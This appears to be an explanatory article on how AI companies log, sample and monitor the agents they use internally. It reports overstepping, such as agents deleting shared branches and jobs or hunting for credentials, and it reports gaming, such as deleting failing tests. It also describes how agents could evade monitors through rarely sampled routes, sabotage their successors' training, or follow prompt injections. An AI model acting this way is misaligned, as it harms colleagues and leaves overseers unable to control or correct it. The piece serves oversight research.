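# How AI companies monitor the AI agents they use internally

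## What are AI companies' internal agents, and why monitor them?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a code repository or a web browser. The companies that develop the most capable models also use them internally. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, now use agents for much of their own programming, along with research and operations work. A company's use of its own model for its own work is called internal deployment, whether or not it ever releases the model. Because the agents act on real systems, often with nobody watching, the companies also monitor them. They record what the agents do, and people or, far more often, other AI models search those records for signs of trouble.

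Anthropic's staff get new frontier models before customers do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 as widely used within the company for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without a human operator. By August, staff were heavily using a model that customers could not get. Anthropic called it Model 2 and rated it above Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

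### From instruction to merged change

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a typical task for an internal agent. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Within about two hours, Claude found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates the same work would take a person two to three days.

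The engineer types an instruction to find out why jobs have been crashing since last night and fix the problem. The instruction goes to a scaffold, the software around a model that turns it into an agent (Claude Code is one example). The scaffold passes the instruction to the model, which writes out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it acts. The model then makes a tool call, a single action on a system outside the model. In this case, the tool call is a command that searches the crash logs. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result, the model reasons again, and the loop repeats, perhaps hundreds of times. The agent reads configuration files, changes a setting, and starts a small test job. When that job crashes too, the agent tries a different setting. It may also start subagents, further agents that each take a piece of the task and get their instructions from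 the first agent rather than from the engineer.

Some of those tool calls could do damage. Claude Code can ask the user before it runs a command or modifies a file, and it did so by default until August 2026, but people tire of approving requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them. Auto mode instead uses a second model to judge the riskier tool calls and stop those that look dangerous. This is a blocking check, meaning that an action must pass it before taking effect. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans from 14 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Two members of the Claude Code team had already told him that almost everyone at Anthropic uses it. So the engineer in the example may well be doing something else while the agent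 works.

Once the agent has a fix, it saves the edited files on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the shared code, and proposes merging it into the shared codebase. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. The engineer should read the change too, but may not read it closely. Anthropic has conceded that teams may accept changes "they don't fully understand", as quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Once the change merges, other people's work starts to depend on it.

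The job leaves a trajectory (many companies say "transcript"), which is the full record of its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. A monitor, meaning a model or program that reads an agent's activity and flags what looks wrong, can review the trajectory afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the usual arrangement. The monitor reviews actions the agent has already carried out, which is called offline monitoring, and human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide what to do about it. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring.

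### The scale of internal use

Nearly every figure on scale comes from the companies themselves. They publish voluntarily, and each picks its own measures, as Pistillo and colleagues complain.

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026 the share was above 80%, and by November it was above 90%, according to an Anthropic statement that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Over roughly the same period, the typical engineer's output also grew, to eight times as much merged code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns against reading much into that multiple, because lines of code measure quantity and the true productivity gain is almost certainly smaller. The share of code Claude writes also doesn't show who decided what to build. That is harder to measure, so Anthropic has started an index of how much research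 Claude leads.

Anthropic said that in August its main internal platform was typically running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at once, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In the same disclosure, it said that agents made more than a billion decisions that month. If both numbers describe the same platform, each of the 30,000 agents made a decision about every 80 seconds on average.

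OpenAI measures its internal use of agents by running time. In mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By November the figure was 5.7. An agent workday is eight hours of continuous running, explains the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), so an agent stuck in a loop all day adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem. The same article reports that by mid-October over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen, too many for one person to follow step by step. At list prices, the median researcher's use cost $2,400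 a day in October, and use at the 90th percentile cost $23,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

### What can go wrong

An agent that can edit shared code and start training jobs can also break them. In this setting, Anthropic is most concerned about sabotage, which its risk report defines as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The definition does not require bad intent, so it includes a model that corrupts the results of safety research by accident.

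Anthropic considers two extremes when judging how likely serious harm is. If models could not reliably do complex technical work, and people reviewed everything they produced, serious harm would be very unlikely. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would be "highly plausible", and its likelihood would depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well people monitored them. In February the company rated the risk very low but not negligible. In August it raised the rating to low, which SiliconANGLE reports was a response to security incidents involving Anthropic's models.

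Pistillo and colleagues describe a worse possibility, a "misalignment cycle". Agents now help to train and test the models that will replace them. A misaligned agent could distort its successor's training and also spoil the evaluations meant to detect the problem, so that each generation inherits the misalignment and is more capable. This scenario is hypothetical, but even someone who doubts it may want monitoring because of the much less serious incidents in the published entries from Anthropic's own log of agent misbehaviour, such as deleted branches, a misplaced login token, and attempted changes to a live database.

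Alongside those entries, the auto mode article lists reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The list is useful, but it needs one addition.

Agents can make honest errors, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or someone else's branch for their own. They also often do poor work. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Even work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to fix, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

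An agent overreaches when it understands the user's goal and tries to achieve it, but goes beyond what the user authorised. One Anthropic user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local ones. Another agent hit a login error during a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials.

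A model is misaligned when it acts on aims or methods that its developer and user would reject, as opposed to making a mistake. A mild form is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by deleting a test that its code fails. In the severe form, an agent has a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice. By September, OpenAI had begun publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Misalignment can be hard to distinguish from overreach, because an agent that takes a colleague's credential without permission runs the same command whether it is acting for the user or for some other end.

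Finally, a person may be steering the agent. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a file or web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Insiders, employees who tell an agent to do harm, are an addition to Anthropic's list.

### Why one signal rarely serves for all of them

Suppose an agent uploads a file of passwords to an outside address. It may have mistaken the address for an internal one, or wanted help with debugging and never considered who else could read the file. It may also have been collecting passwords for a purpose of its own, or following instructions on a web page. Anthropic points out that a blocking check doesn't need to identify the cause, because it should stop the upload in every case. But this works only when the action itself looks dangerous, and many harmful actions don't.

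When an action looks ordinary, where to find evidence of a problem depends on the type of problem. An honest error leaves no trace of bad intent in the agent's reasoning, so a monitor has to check outside facts, such as who owns the branch. Overreach shows up only when a monitor compares the action with what the user allowed, because the reasoning reads like competent problem-solving. For misalignment, the chain of thought may be the best evidence, provided the model writes its real reasons there. For an injection, the evidence is in the text that the tools returned.

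For auto mode, Anthropic tried a version of giving one monitor all the information, and found that it did worse at catching overreach. The check the company settled on reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Leaving out the agent's own prose prevents the agent from arguing for approval, and leaving out tool results keeps instructions planted in them away from the check. As a result, the check cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. It also relies on what the user says to decide what is allowed, so a dishonest employee's request could count as permission. A separate monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought fills some of these gaps, and Anthropic treats the two as complementary.

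### Why people cannot read it all

Having people read every transcript instead would take roughly 100,000 to 200,000 full-time readers at Anthropic. The company does not publish its number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues estimate 50 to 100 million a week, based on its offline monitor flagging roughly 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand. The staffing figure assumes a 40-hour week and five minutes per transcript, which is quick for the record of a long job. About 50 of the week's transcripts reach a human reviewer, a figure that also appears in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

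| What people would read each week | Transcripts | Hours | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, on the low estimate | 50 million | 4.2 million | about 104,000 |
| Everything the monitor flags | 100,000 | 8,300 | about 210 |
| What reaches reviewers now | 50 | 4 | a tenth of one |

These numbers are rough. They cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and leave out the engineers who loosely watch their own agents, but no plausible correction would make the top row feasible. Five minutes isn't always enough either. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, and they generated 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. At three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, reading them all would take about 6.8 million hours, or about 3,800 working years. Pistillo and colleagues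 estimate 3,500 to 4,500 working years.

Reading a random sample would help find common faults but would do little to find rare ones. If one transcript in a million contained something serious, there would be 50 such cases a week in the low estimate, and a team that read 50 random transcripts a week would expect to wait nearly four centuries to find its first. At this volume, a machine has to select what people read. This monitor needs high recall, meaning that it flags a large share of the truly bad cases, because the cases it misses go unread. It also needs high precision, meaning that a large share of its flags are truly bad cases, so that reviewers don't miss those cases among the false alarms.

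### Where agents act, what they did, and whether the work is right

A monitor can only catch problems in activity that reaches it, so companies need to know where their agents act. The usual measure is coverage, the share of agent activity that reaches a monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's internal monitoring from inside the company and found that it missed all subagent calls and did not cover traffic outside Claude Code. In the crash example, the engineer's session could have shown nothing wrong while an unmonitored subagent did the damage.

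Most people use "monitoring" to mean judging what an agent did. This involves reading the trajectory, or checking a tool call before it runs, to see whether the agent stayed within its task and permissions.

Checking whether the output is correct requires other evidence, such as tests, code review, or a second run of the experiment. An agent that behaves well can still ship a fix that later fails. If an agent uses a credential nobody gave it to produce a working fix, a reviewer who reads only the finished code won't find out.

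## How does a company know where its agents are acting?

Ordinary security logs give a company a first view of where its agents are acting. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to gather its main security logs in one system and automatically detect access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These plans accompanied its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments it has revised several times (Anthropic, 2023). But such logs typically tie each action to an account, and an agent often acts through the account of whoever started it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the company's internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access.

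### What a useful record contains

If the agent in the crash example stops the wrong job while using the engineer's login, the cluster's log shows only that the engineer stopped a job. An investigator needs more information to work out what happened.

| What to record | In the crash example | The problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | The model and its version, the scaffold, and an ID for this run | Nobody can tell the agent's commands from the engineer's own |
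| Who started it, and with what instruction | The engineer, who asked for a fix to last night's crashes | A monitor cannot compare the action with what the user allowed |
| Its permissions | Which files and jobs it may change, and whether it must ask first | A permitted action looks the same as a workaround |
| Which system it acted on | The shared cluster | A harmless command on a test copy looks the same as a harmful one on a live system |
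| Which agents it started | Any subagents, each with its own ID and its parent's | Damage by a subagent has no link to the session behind it |

These details have to exist from the start, since nobody can reliably add an ID to a run that has already finished. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It puts "traceable identity" and "auditability" at the design stage, before operation and monitoring. It also puts least privilege there, the old security rule that an account should have only the permissions its task requires.

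Narrow permissions reduce what a company has to watch, though perhaps not by much. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview worked extensively as an autonomous agent inside Anthropic. It had access to computing resources but no permission to manage access controls, which should stop it from simply granting itself more access. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions it assessed, and that limited permissions alone could not rule out any of the model's routes to serious harm.

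Subagents are easy to lose track of, as METR's finding about Anthropic's pipeline showed. If each subagent's record includes its parent's ID, a reviewer can follow the chain of parent agents back to a person. The record should also include the subagent's own permissions, which may be looser than its parent's.

The log should also be kept where the agent can't change it, because an agent with a command line can often delete or edit files on the machine it is using. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineer's commentary on the company's August disclosures, suggests that the script that launches an agent should first write the task ID, the launch options and the target paths to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. There would then be proof that the agent had started even if it crashed or misbehaved. This doesn't work if an employee launches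 the agent some other way, because the script that writes to the log never runs.

### Where agents run, and which places are hard to log

The scaffold can record the most about an agent, because every tool call and result passes through it. It can also record whether the agent has to ask before acting. The servers that run the model can log only the text going in and out, but they can do so for every agent that calls them, whatever scaffold it uses. The system on which an agent acts can log effects, such as a deleted job or a connection to an outside address. A company that wants a full record of what an agent did has to join these logs, which requires a shared ID.

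Agents are easiest to track in standard coding tools, because thousands of sessions run through the same scaffold and the company can build logging into it once. Anthropic began with these tools, and its February 2026 Risk Report describes the company's system as offline monitoring "of Claude Code use".

Agents are harder to identify when employees access the model directly. An employee can write a short program that sends requests through the API, the interface other software uses to reach the model, and gives the model whatever tools the employee chooses. The server receives the requests, but they may not be labeled as coming from an agent. Anthropic searches the traffic for "markers of using tools", according to a passage from its August 2026 Risk Report quoted by the AI commentator Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. That search could miss tool calls if the employee's program formats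 them in an unusual way.

Models also act through tools during training and evaluation, but a program starts these runs and often nobody is at a keyboard, so the answer to "who started it" may be a team or a configuration file. The cyber evaluations behind the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July ran on dedicated infrastructure, cut off from its sensitive internal systems and without its usual classifiers and monitoring. Such isolation protects the company but can also leave the runs outside its normal logging. Outside firms host some evaluations, so part of the evidence may be on another company's machines. Even a deliberate search can miss runs. When Anthropic went through about 141,000 evaluation transcripts, it missed a set that had also had internet access, and found it only in August.

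A model that loses reward during training whenever a monitor flags it may learn to avoid being flagged without stopping the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it built for risky training tasks in summer 2026 to avoid encouraging this.

A compute cluster logs jobs, and one job can contain a single agent or hundreds. An agent may also start another job containing more agents. Clusters deserve particular care because they can hold a company's most sensitive resources. Anthropic says it has been retiring old infrastructure configurations and recording more of what happens on each machine so that it can see unexpected behaviour as it occurs.

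Agents that run locally are also hard to track. A researcher may build a modified scaffold and run it on a laptop, and nobody else may know it exists. Its log may never leave the laptop. If the model runs on company servers, the company can still record the requests sent to it, but may not know which files the agent changed or what its commands did.

### Published coverage

OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest, less than 0.1%, came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups. To cover it, the company has to find each unusual set-up and then connect it to the monitor separately. Computing cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, because having a model read another 0.1% would cost very little.

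The 99.9% figure also depends on OpenAI's count of its total traffic. OpenAI presumably has some record of the traffic it doesn't monitor, or it couldn't estimate the gap. But any agents missing from that record are left out of the total, so they don't change the percentage, however many there are.

In August 2026, OpenAI set a broader goal of covering all workloads connected to tools. This goal matches the risk better because it includes agents that do work other than coding. But the March figure does not show how close OpenAI was to meeting it.

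Anthropic has published more detail in its August Risk Report, which describes the position as of 15 July. The security blog ai.rud.is lists the sampling rates by type of traffic in its commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The table follows that list and the wording Zvi quotes. A prompt here is everything sent to the model in one request, and a completion is what the model writes back. Extended thinking is a mode in which the model reasons at length before replying.

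| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Completion only | All |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
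| All traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, not consistently |

Anything the completion-only monitor flags also goes to the monitor that reads prompts. According to ai.rud.is, about half of all tokens from agent scaffolds reach the prompt-reading monitor at some point. One likely reason this share exceeds the 25% sampling rate is that a scaffold usually sends the conversation so far with each new request, so a request sampled late in a job includes many of the earlier steps.

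The rates apply to most internal users. Anthropic also excludes some non-coding use from offline monitoring, although it logs most of what it excludes. Leaving use unmonitored is less serious than not logging it, because the company can review stored transcripts later if it has reason to worry.

Two of Anthropic's admissions are more troubling: a model with enough understanding of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps, and there are some simple ways to disable the monitoring. The company withholds the details from the public version; according to ai.rud.is, this is to keep them out of search indexes and training data. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not name these. That is mildly reassuring about current models, but it is weak evidence about what an agent might discover while working inside the company.

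Zvi proposes giving every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks, so that no kind of activity is certain to escape review. The 0.02% sample of all traffic comes closest to this, but Anthropic says it is not consistent.

On 31 August Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". The announcement included no new sampling rates, so the July figures remain the most detailed public account, but they probably understate how much the company now reads.

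### Why 99.9% and 0.2% cannot be ranked

OpenAI's 99.9% and Anthropic's 0.2% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI watches its agents 500 times as closely. OpenAI's figure is the share of its internal coding traffic that is monitored. Anthropic's applies to the API traffic left over after the common scaffolds, much of which might not count as coding traffic at OpenAI.

The closest match to OpenAI's figure is the top row of Anthropic's table, where the company reads everything, but the two still aren't comparable. Anthropic's row covers only completions with extended thinking from most internal users. Its first monitor also receives only the completion, whereas OpenAI says its monitor receives the full context, including everything the agent saw and did. Readers also can't combine Anthropic's five rows into one overall percentage, because the published rates don't include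 the volume of each type of traffic.

The unit matters as well. Imagine a company where 100 employees run 10,000 monitored sessions a week, each 10,000 tokens long. One of those employees also runs a single unlogged agent on a sensitive cluster, and it uses a million tokens. The company could truthfully report any of these figures:

| What it counts | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Trajectories | 99.99% |
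| Tokens | 99% |
| Employees whose agents it monitors completely | 99% |
| Agent activity on that cluster, if nobody else runs agents there | 0% |

A company that reported only the first figure would appear to have almost complete coverage while missing the agent that mattered most. OpenAI's 99.9% may have a similar gap. A count of "coding traffic" could well leave out evaluations, and the sandbox escape that OpenAI disclosed in July happened during one. For a fair comparison, both companies would have to publish coverage for the same units and the same kinds of activity, with separate figures for their most sensitive systems.

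### The odds of reading a bad action

Sampling can be a reasonable way to save money, and a simple calculation shows what a company gives up. If a monitor reads a random share *p* of actions, any one action escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If an agent takes *n* bad actions and the monitor samples each one independently, all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the monitor reads at least one is therefore

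1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Setting this equal to one half and solving for *n* gives the number of actions needed for an even chance, *n* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. For small *p*, this is roughly 0.7 divided by *p*. The last column below is for a hypothetical fault that occurs once a day.

| Share read | Bad actions for a 50% chance of reading one | For a 95% chance | Days to an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
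| 25% | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 14 |
| 0.2% | 347 | 1,497 | 347, or more than 11 months |
| 0.02% | 3,466 | 14,978 | 3,466, or about 9½ years |

A 0.2% sample will therefore include examples of a bad habit that shows up thousands of times a week, but it will almost certainly miss a single disastrous command, which has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. The 0.2% rate applies to the traffic where, according to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred.

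The odds of an action reaching the monitor could be better than the table suggests. Because prompts repeat earlier steps, an action at step 40 of a 100-step job may appear again in each of the next 60 requests. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, those 61 chances raise the odds from 0.2% to about 11.5%. This assumes that the scaffold doesn't trim old steps and that the monitor checks them when it reads a much later request.

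The odds of catching bad actions could also be worse. If a company samples whole trajectories, 347 bad actions in the same trajectory count as one draw, so at a sampling rate of 0.2% the monitor will miss all of them 499 times out of 500. A monitor can also fail to recognise a bad action that it reads. A recall of 50% effectively halves the sampling rate, so at 0.2% it takes 693 bad actions instead of 347 to have an even chance of a flag.

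A more basic problem is that the formula assumes an agent does not choose where to act. If an agent takes ten bad actions through a common coding tool sampled at 25%, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one, but if it takes them through a route sampled at 0.2%, the chance is only 2%. An agent that wanted to avoid detection, and knew which route was which, would use the rarely sampled one. An agent with no such aim could also end up using that route because a researcher gave it an unusual scaffold.

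### The deleted jobs

The formula is even simpler when *p* is zero. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its offline monitoring did not cover it either. According to ai.rud.is's account of the August Risk Report, legacy instructions caused the main agent to start subagents with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which makes Claude Code act without asking for approval. The subagents were also unmonitored.

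Anthropic learned that the agents were running when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitor had flagged the agents, and none could have.

Anthropic believes the subagent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. This is a plausible guess, but Anthropic cannot confirm it because it has no monitoring record. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* attributes the uncertainty about the agent's intent to missing logs. A trajectory might have shown whether the subagent checked who owned the jobs, or what its parent had told it to do. It might also have shown that the subagent knowingly deleted other people's jobs.

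The missing record also limits what anyone can say about the other subagents. They could also act without approval, and if one had changed something without causing obvious damage, nobody would have had the same reason to investigate.

The same Risk Report describes another logging failure, which had a better outcome because the transcripts survived. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. These were contractors' conversations, so the case is limited evidence about agents. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with a newer model,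 reviewed 62 flagged conversations that were not part of deliberate testing, and found no evidence of concerning misuse. That search could have missed something, but no such search was possible for the deleted jobs.

Anthropic says it now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the subagents from skipping permission checks. In the August report, it also acknowledged that offline monitoring still did not cover all employees, or all usage on clusters with very sensitive resources. The expansion announced on 31 August should have narrowed this gap, but it covers only "most" forms of agentic use.

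### Finding agents that nobody logged

Comparing records from systems that fail independently is a better way to discover agents than waiting for damage. The engineer's commentary proposes that a separate service issue a receipt, with a task ID, before it lets a request through, and that an automated check later match the receipts against the logs. For agents, the company would compare the requests that reach the model servers with the trajectories that reach the monitor. A long run of tool-using requests with no matching trajectory would point to an agent that somebody forgot to log.

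A company can also check its network logs, which can show that an agent contacted an outside system even if nobody reads the agent's transcript. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the evaluation incidents, US congressman Greg Casar asked whether anyone at the company or at the outside firm Irregular had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, when the transcript review began. He had asked this before, and wrote that Anthropic's first response did not address it.

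Comparing records finds unlogged agents only after they have started. Anthropic is also building controls on internal inference (running its models for its own staff) to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. In principle, this is a stronger approach than adding logging to each scaffold separately, because every agent that uses the company's servers has to pass through the same point. However, the announcement describes the controls only as a way to prevent accidental use, and it is harder to stop an employee or agent that deliberately looks for a way around them.

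Anthropic's longer-term goal is what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. In the text that Zvi quotes, the company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by employees or models. How much the logs cover depends on what counts as critical. The agent that deleted the jobs was acting on an open-ended task and some old instructions, neither of which would obviously have counted as critical, though the cluster would have. A useful rule might therefore be to log every agent that can reach a sensitive system, whatever its task.

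## How can it tell how much work has been handed to agents?

Delegation is how much of a task, including its decisions, people leave to an agent without getting involved. A complete log can show that an agent ran on a sensitive cluster for six hours without making clear whether an engineer directed it throughout or gave it one instruction and left. Companies estimate delegation from usage records, mostly the same session logs that feed their monitors, and sometimes by asking staff.

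Anthropic's argument that its sabotage risk is low depends partly on how much work it has handed to agents. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists circumstances that would cast doubt on the argument. One is that models do nearly all the important work in a critical safety or security research function, and no human expert routinely reviews that work closely enough to spot serious problems. Anthropic can't know whether this has happened unless it measures how much work it delegates.

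### Asking the staff

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, and it published the results that December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs only a light check.

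The interviews help explain why people used Claude heavily but fully delegated little of their work. People gave Claude tasks that were easy to verify, low-stakes, or boring. They kept high-level design and anything that needed "taste" for themselves, although many said this boundary moved as the models improved.

The survey has weaknesses, most of which Anthropic points out. About half the respondents answered a post on Slack, the workplace chat service, and the rest answered direct messages to 207 people, so enthusiasts are probably over-represented. Nobody answered anonymously, because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, starts by asking for the respondent's name. It also asks people to recall their AI use a year earlier in bands of 20 percentage points, so someone at 21% and someone at 39% would give the same answer. The reported rise in use from 28% to 59% of work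 over a year is therefore rough.

### Chains of actions and human turns

For the same study, Anthropic analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Between those months, the longest run of consecutive tool calls in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of messages a person sent fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

Both changes suggest that staff were leaving more to Claude, but the work had changed too. The share of sessions spent building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and average task difficulty from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. A new feature usually takes more steps than a small fix, so the chains would probably have lengthened even if people had supervised each kind of task as before. Comparing similar tasks in the two months would separate these effects.

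Fewer human turns can also mean that the agent needs less help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that people had just stopped paying attention. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so a failure that neither Claude nor the user noticed would have counted as a success.

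### Length of uninterrupted work

Most of the February 2026 study covers everyone who uses Claude Code interactively, so it describes customers more than staff. It measured how long Claude worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

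Anthropic calls an agent's running time an imperfect proxy for autonomy. One of its fast modes generates text 2.5 times as quickly as the normal setting, which could cut a 45-minute stretch to as little as 18 minutes while leaving the same decisions to the agent. Similarly, an agent that splits an hour's work among four subagents may finish in 15 minutes. A company that measured only running time would then conclude that people had delegated less, even though the agent had done the same work.

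When OpenAI reports how many agents its researchers run at once, it uses each day's peak and counts subagents as well as the agents people started themselves. A researcher who briefs four agents therefore counts the same as one who briefs a single agent that starts three more, even though the second researcher wrote only one of the four sets of instructions. A separate count of agents started by other agents would show the difference.

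### Approvals and interruptions

At the time of this study, users had to choose to turn off Claude Code's approval requests. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Auto mode is now the default on most plans, so this signal is much less useful. A session with no manual approvals may only show that the user kept the default setting.

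Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times. Anthropic sees the two trends as a sign that people move from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but averages can't show that the people who stopped approving are the ones who interrupt. Interruptions are also fairly rare. A typical session has about four turns, so if each turn had an independent 9% chance of interruption, around two thirds of sessions would have none.

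Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than supervising it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to give Claude missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Someone reading a log that records only human turns can't tell whether an engineer noticed a mistake or was answering Claude's question.

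### Who chose the goal

These signals describe how a session proceeds but don't show who chose its purpose. Anthropic explains why this matters by comparing Claude with a new employee. At first the employee gets a specified task, such as repairing a broken export button. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. In June 2026 the company said Claude still fell well short when choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

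How much an agent decides for itself also depends on the type of work. Anthropic (2026) notes in its June Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, that building a website leaves far more to the model's judgement than translating a document does. A long translation job might involve hundreds of actions but hardly any choices.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure directly who makes the decisions. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, so it too is mostly about customers. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and credited each one to Claude or the user. It also sorted them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to edit and which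 commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Claude tended to take more actions after each prompt when users left more of the decisions to it. The average was about ten actions. When users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight, and when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16.

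Long chains of actions are also associated with expertise. In sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, each prompt led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Anthropic's classifier identified experts partly by how precisely they gave directions and what they asked Claude to verify. A long chain may therefore follow from a careful instruction by someone who knows exactly what the result should look like, so it is not reliable evidence of neglect.

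The value of a human turn also depends on the user's expertise. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in success that Anthropic could verify, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. In the 2025 interviews, some Anthropic engineers worried that relying too much on Claude would make them lose the skills they need to supervise it. If that happened, the number of human turns could stay the same while the supervision got worse.

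### Two sessions of equal length

Suppose two engineers each run an agent for an hour, and each agent makes 60 tool calls.

In session A, the engineer wants to speed up the code that loads training data. She writes a page of instructions that lists the files, the method and the tests the result must pass. She turns on automatic approval and watches the agent work. After 45 tool calls, she sees that the agent is about to weaken one of the tests, so she stops and corrects it. The agent finishes in another 15 calls, and she reads the changes.

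In session B, the engineer asks the agent to make training cheaper, then joins a meeting. He has left manual approval on, so he approves each action on his phone, usually within a second. The agent stops nine times to propose its next step, and each time he types "yes". The agent also starts three subagents.

Each session involves ten planning decisions. The engineer in session A makes nine of them, while the engineer in session B makes only the first, which is choosing the goal.

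| Signal | Session A | Session B | Which looks more delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | Neither |
| Human turns | 2 | 10 | A |
| Longest chain of tool calls | 45 | 8 | A |
| Actions approved automatically | 100% | 0% | A |
| Interruptions | 1 | 0 | B |
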